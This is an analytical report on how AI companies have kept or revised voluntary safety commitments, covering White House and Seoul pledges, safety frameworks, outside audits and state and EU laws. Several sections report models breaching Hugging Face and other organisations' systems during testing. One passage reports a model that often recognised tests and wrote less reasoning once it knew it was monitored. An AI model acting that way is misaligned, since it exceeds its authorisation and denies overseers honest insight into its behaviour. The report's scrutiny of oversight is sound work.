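The 92% average for watermarks partly reflects automatic points. Eight companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, so each got all four points. Removing those 32 points from both the score and the possible total lowers the overall average to 50%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on watermarks, although Apple scored zero.

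### How one point is decided

One security question is whether a company gives access to its model weights only to people who need it for their jobs. To get the point, a company had to have published evidence that it restricts access to the weights specifically. Controls on data or code didn't count.

OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service that manages employees' access to sensitive resources, including model weights. In its safety framework, Anthropic had described tools for managing access, but it hadn't specifically said that they covered weights, so it got zero. Cohere also got zero because it had described limiting access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, which isn't the same as limiting access to weights.

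That is a strict standard, and the researchers don't seem to have applied it evenly. Wang and colleagues gave Google and Microsoft the point, but their justification cites general access controls and doesn't mention weights. Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Anthropic would have tied with OpenAI for first place if it had received this one. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, though no plausible rescoring would bring Apple close to the leaders.

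### Silence and broken promises

The study measures what companies disclose, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it gets the same score as one that ignored it. Anthropic's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that any employee could copy Claude. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue that the public should still be able to check the promises, because companies made them publicly, partly to earn the public's trust.

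The reply is strongest where the companies promised disclosure itself. They promised to publish reports on major new models and to disclose their red-teaming procedures, so silence on those subjects is close to a breach. The reply is weaker on security, because the companies promised to protect the weights but not to describe the protections, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues answer that for each security question, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably say more without much risk. That seems right, but it makes the 11 zeros evidence of secrecy rather than of poor security. Some of the zeros also matter less because Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI had released the weights of the models on which they were scored, so the promise to protect those weights mattered only before the release.

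A disclosure score can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, on the grounds that it covered problems with models. Yet a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said the programme excluded such problems, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Stein-Perlman also said the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The promise was worded so loosely that even these programmes arguably fulfilled it.

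The score doesn't measure the quality of the work either. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI compressed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still got full marks for red-teaming, because the study examined a later model, o1, whose published report covered every listed danger. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct undermined that step.

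### Would they have done it anyway?

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise had changed anything, because the study doesn't compare the signatories with companies that didn't sign or with their own behavior before July 2023.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. The September group had only two months less to comply, and both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored 37%, like much of the September group. This supports their explanation, although Inflection's score may also reflect the loss of most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

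Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, predicts the scores better than the date of signing does. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership also earned points directly, since the researchers counted it as evidence of information sharing. But these six are among the largest and richest developers, with staff to write safety reports and strong reasons to look responsible.

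Companies were clearly doing some of what they promised before they promised it. OpenAI had used outside experts to red-team GPT-4 and published a report on its risks in March 2023, and it opened its bug bounty in April. Adobe and Microsoft had been working on labels for digital images since at least 2021. The promises may have prompted other steps. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement. They must have planned it beforehand, but quite possibly with the announcement in mind. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. The government might not have got that access if it had asked for nothing earlier, though the institute's own work probably mattered more than a commitment signed a year before.

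### The Seoul deadline

The next major set of promises is a better test because it had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed in Washington. The newcomers were xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and the Emirati organisations G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. All 16 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to explain when a risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This filled the gap that Ee and O'Brien had noticed, although each company could set its own limits.

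Three of the signatories had published frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days beforehand. Naver followed later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit. xAI released a draft that month, missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August. At least ten of the 16 signatories had published a framework or a draft on time or close to it. Others, apparently including Mistral and Zhipu, had nothing comparable ready.

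The rush in February is the best evidence that a voluntary promise can change what companies do. Five companies that had not yet published a framework did so within about ten days of each other, probably because of the deadline. Missing it would have been embarrassing, since anyone could check whether a company had published one.

Publishing a safety framework is much easier than following it when compliance becomes expensive. A July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

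### Are companies disclosing less than before?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies on whistleblowers. The score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, which seems to show that disclosure hasn't lasted, but the index doesn't test any promise to a government. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the study of the White House commitments, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

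*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote most of its questions. Fifty-five are new, 36 are revised and nine are unchanged. Many became harder. A developer could once get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. To get credit for a test that outsiders can repeat, it has to publish the code and the prompts. A few questions became easier, since developers now have to name only their five largest data sources of each type instead of all of them. Stanford HAI included a caveat about the new criteria in its announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but the reported drop in transparency has circulated widely without it.

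The group of companies changed too. Microsoft, which had done fairly well in 2024, declined to take part. xAI and Midjourney entered with 14 points each, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored below average. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to about 49. Most of the 17-point drop therefore comes from the change in companies, and some of the remaining six points must come from the harder questions.

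Still, some companies did become less transparent. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024, then stopped. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although both wrote their own reports for the index in both years. Writing a report normally helps, because a company knows where its information is and can publish more of it on request. The number of developers submitting reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, which harder questions can't explain. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, and one company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

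IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It sells mainly to businesses, which may value the information, and it isn't competing to build the most advanced models, so rivals would gain less from its secrets. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek an excellent one.

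### Which promises companies keep

The 16 signatories of the White House commitments kept some parts of a single promise more often than others. All 16 had published a description of what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, and 15 had listed prohibited uses, which their lawyers would have wanted anyway. Only five had published tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons, and only five had published the results of adversarial testing. Either kind of result could embarrass a company or delay a sale.

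Information sharing follows the same pattern. Every signatory had joined a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show a lasting arrangement for giving the government information that wasn't already public. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given real authority to their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. That authority matters when a safety team disagrees with a product team, and using it then costs the company money.

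Cost only partly explains which promises companies kept. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, although a public course would cost these firms almost nothing. The standard was high (OpenAI and Microsoft's $2 million fund for AI literacy didn't meet it), but the promise was also vague and had no deadline, so nobody could easily accuse a company of breaking it. Bug bounties are cheap too, yet eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. Inviting strangers to look for flaws exposes a company to embarrassment as well as expense.

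Companies have therefore mostly kept promises that took little effort, were easy to see and were close to what they already did. The Seoul deadline suggests they will also do something new if the task is specific and failure would be obvious. They have been much less willing to reveal information that helps rivals, critics or people with a legal claim against them.

A legal duty doesn't immediately overcome that reluctance either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which copyright holders could use against them. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, months before the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine them. Small open-source teams had already published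 theirs, so the work of preparing a summary can't have been the main obstacle.

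## What happens to a company's own safety rules when keeping them is costly?

Companies gave up very little by adopting the first safety frameworks, because no model came close to the dangers the frameworks described. Anthropic published the earliest one in September 2023 and promised to stop if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Models have since reached some of the danger levels in these frameworks, and several leading developers have rewritten their promises.

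### From threshold to release

A safety framework starts with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company has to add safeguards or halt. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

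Staff then test the model, for example by asking it questions that a weapon-maker would need to answer, or by comparing how well novices do a task with and without its help. If they don't try hard to bring out the model's abilities, it will look safer than it is. They can't have anyone build a real weapon with its help, so someone has to judge how much danger a test score implies. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's weapons threshold, and it applied stronger safeguards without waiting for proof.

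Those safeguards include bug bounties, better protection for the model's weights, and filters with exemptions for trusted users. The company can release the model once the safeguards are good enough, and should hold it back until then.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder, as is Amodei, the chief executive, so both people who decide whether a delay is necessary have founders' stakes in the company.

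OpenAI's leaders can override the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to end that power. The index also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following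 them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can greatly accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

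Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, or against one whose safety measures Anthropic can't verify. In the game between two companies, a company loses the most by testing longer in this kind of race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the choice to the company.

The company's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if rivals didn't match them, but the main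 promise read as unconditional, and many people took it that way.

OpenAI made its safety rules depend on competitors' actions ten months before Anthropic did. Its December 2023 framework allowed it to deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to keep developing only those rated "high" or lower. In April 2025 it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and reduce what its own safeguards could achieve.

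In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases this as OpenAI saying it might have to cut corners if someone else does, which is harsher than what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

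Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer applies them. This is a fair argument about safeguards against theft, since a thief who can't get Google's model weights may steal another developer's.

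In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. This promise always depended on other developers, because Meta's model would no longer be unique once a rival's model offered the same help. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the companies that have since weakened or dropped a pause pledge, but its key findings don't quote the changed wording or give Meta's reason.

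### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute, a non-profit, grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as military use, whistleblower protection and tests for dangerous capabilities. Seven reviewers graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. The reviewers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode.

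| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could escape human control. The reviewers also criticised the frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, had published no framework, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks by February 2025.

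The most important finding for self-regulation is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Readers can accept this finding even if they don't trust the grades. The institute campaigns against the rapid development of advanced AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute also organised, and whether the company engaged with the institute's survey. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need.

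Grades depend on the panel's judgment, and a different panel might well give Mistral a D. Changes to a framework are easier to verify because anyone can compare successive versions, and Anthropic doesn't deny dropping its promise.

### When companies did slow down

Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Rodriguez may be describing the same pause in reporting that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking.

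The safety testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When it learned that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns.

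Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was probably holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said the company had likely lost much of a lead of several months as a result. On 30 November he announced another delay, to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers must slow down enough to be safe.

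Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

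In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is presumably this small because other companies keep working and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, but it illustrates Anthropic's own argument that one developer can't do much to slow the field.

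Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk in its October prospectus. The delay is probably real, because a false prospectus carries legal penalties. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but some funds had to buy them because a stock index was adding the company that day.

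Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improve. This may cost it more than the training delay, because it earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

Amodei presented all these steps as voluntary, and the remaining promises in Anthropic's policy didn't clearly require them. A company can therefore drop a rule about pausing and still pause, but outsiders can't predict when it will pause, and rivals can't plan around it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

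### What an outside reviewer can force

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company that reaches it could soon have models far more dangerous than the ones it has tested. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of progress because of AI.

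"Double" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to make training three times as effective in a year, or nine times as effective together. Two years at that rate would make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9), and a company moving at double speed would get there in one year.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly examined Anthropic's claims about this risk. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations,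 although AI companies give it free access to their models.

In results published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

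On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones. Judging by the timing, METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis.

The public can check only part of METR's work. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly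 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible and support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It could embarrass Anthropic, but it couldn't make the company publish the evidence, change a safeguard or stop a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these evaluators get less than the employee-like access originally promised because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September calls for similar oversight.

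Anthropic now has surprisingly few obligations when a model meets the threshold. It must get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if it redacts important parts of the public version. It also plans ambitious security research and thorough logs of its AI development. It recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to resist most operations by the best state hackers, but it doesn't promise to reach that level itself before continuing. Under its May 2025 policy, it would probably have had to put adequate safeguards in place or stop.

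### Staff and boards

Employees know more about their company than any outside reviewer does. Anthropic promises to show complete risk reports to at least 200 of its employees, and it lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Such agreements can silence people even after they leave. OpenAI gave up a similar practice in 2024 after a public outcry over terms that threatened former employees' shares. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

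The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that researchers can sometimes stop a release by objecting, at least when management is willing to listen. They can also resign. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped bring safety concerns into the mainstream. But a resignation removes a critic from the company, and a determined management can hire someone else.

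Staff face the same competitive problem as their employers. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask their employers to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easier than endorsing a demand to stop.

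A board can legally dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them owned shares that they were about to have a chance to sell. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that a board can't easily use its power against a chief executive whom the staff support, although the dispute wasn't about a safety framework.

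Anthropic's board must approve every change to the policy after consulting the trust. That procedure didn't prevent the company from dropping its promise to pause. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to approve outside reviewers and to request reviews itself, so it can get an independent opinion about a dangerous model. But the policy doesn't give it a general veto over releases.

### Learning or retreat?

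Companies say they revise their safety rules because they have learned more. They argue that nobody knew in 2023 how to measure whether a model could help make a weapon, and that a framework that never changed would soon be useless. Critics say companies are retreating, keeping a rule only until it is about to become a burden. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

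One way to tell the difference is to ask what the company learned. In October 2024 Anthropic began allowing six months instead of three between full sets of tests in some circumstances. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. That is a lesson about testing, though the change also saved money. The February 2026 change was based on a conclusion about competition, that rivals wouldn't stop. Anthropic didn't claim to have found that its models were safer or that pausing wouldn't reduce their dangers.

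On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it required for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, not from an employee stealing the model. This may well be right, but the argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it long before the rule came into force.

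The threshold for AI-accelerated research is harder to judge. Anthropic revised it on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR later reviewed. Under the new wording, a steady rate of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This looks like changing the threshold as the models approached it. Yet in November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. If it had changed the wording only to avoid that admission, it would probably have waited, although its lawyers also had reason to want the risk disclosed.

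Companies have also made some rules stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis that began with a rather negative view of the rewrite, found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and had added regular risk reports. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models used inside the company. But Anthropic's new reporting rules mostly require it to explain decisions that the promise it dropped could have prevented.

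On this evidence, many of the technical revisions reflect what Anthropic has learned, but dropping the promise to pause is a retreat, even if the company's reasons are sincere. Amodei has since called for a law that would let regulators block dangerous training runs at every frontier company, including Anthropic. This fits the company's claim that it objects only to pausing alone. But supporting a law carries little risk for a company until the law has a chance of passing. Anthropic's response to a bill that threatened to delay one of its own models would be stronger evidence.

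## Do voluntary commitments lead to law or take its place?

Voluntary promises can lead to a law by showing legislators what companies can do, or take the place of one by convincing legislators that companies will behave well without it. California, New York and the European Union have turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. The US federal government has mostly relied on promises, the most prominent of which is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by President Trump and the leaders of six companies on 29 September 2026.

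### The summer's incidents

The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into real computer systems during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. In September it said its models had also unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, OpenAI said the models had read public information without compromising the government's systems.

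Other companies besides OpenAI were affected. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the targets never noticed. The public therefore depended on the developers to reveal what had happened.

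In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. If the report is right, this is the kind of failure that outside oversight is supposed to catch.

### One page, four layers

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the accord's main author, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch for technology executives, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Administration officials helped shape the text, but the first version of the government's policy came from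 one of the companies it was meant to restrain.

Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems;
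- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, and neither did the executives from AMD and Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models.

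Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency is assigned to supervise it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* includes a critique by a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, whose team negotiated security agreements with companies. The team's lawyers would have struck out the accord's central phrase, that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which is worded so that nobody can prove a company has broken it.

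That criticism is mostly fair, but a firmer sentence near the end of the text says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Signing the accord required little change from the companies. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that they were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. The 2023 commitments were more detailed, and companies kept them unevenly.

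### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The White House then published the dates below, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor, set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
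| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards, and aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Dates make a promise easier to check. The Seoul deadline of February 2025 probably prompted several companies to publish frameworks they might otherwise have put off, and these dates could have a similar effect on any signatory that has no auditor yet. But a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), they only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

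The task force that Trump announced on 4 October is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, probably too early to draw on any completed audit.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

An outside audit is the most promising part of the accord, because a company has reasons to judge itself leniently. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no required method. The government doesn't choose or approve the auditors, and nobody has to publish what they find. The company will presumably pick the auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to renew the contract.

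The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts the free choice of auditor as an advantage. A government licence can be slow to get, and officials may know less about frontier models than the specialists they are licensing. Cato also expects audits to help courts determine after an accident whether a company was reckless or had followed the best practice of the time.

An auditor who wants to keep a client may report what the client wants to hear. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. They studied 473 factories and changed the rules for about half. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The economists reported in 2013 that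 these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the fee rather than the rechecking. Rechecking would be harder in AI because evaluators don't yet agree on how to test whether a model's controls work, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney. But the payment rule would be easy to copy. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the audited company could assign the auditor.

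American financial auditing uses a weaker remedy. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a committee of independent directors has had to hire them, and a public board has inspected their work. The accord has no equivalent of the public board. It includes a similar committee, but its text doesn't give that committee the power to hire or dismiss the auditor.

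An auditor's freedom to publish matters as much as who pays it. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it could publish only part of what it learned about the company's AI research because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. An auditor on an ordinary commercial contract may not be able to publish any of its findings.

### Safety frameworks become law

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary commitment becoming law. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and sixteen companies later promised in Seoul to write their own. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which made the frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and its final version closely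 follows SB 53.

The EU reached a similar result in a different way. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and the code of practice describes how. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

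| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published in full, apart from redactions | Published, apart from redactions | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
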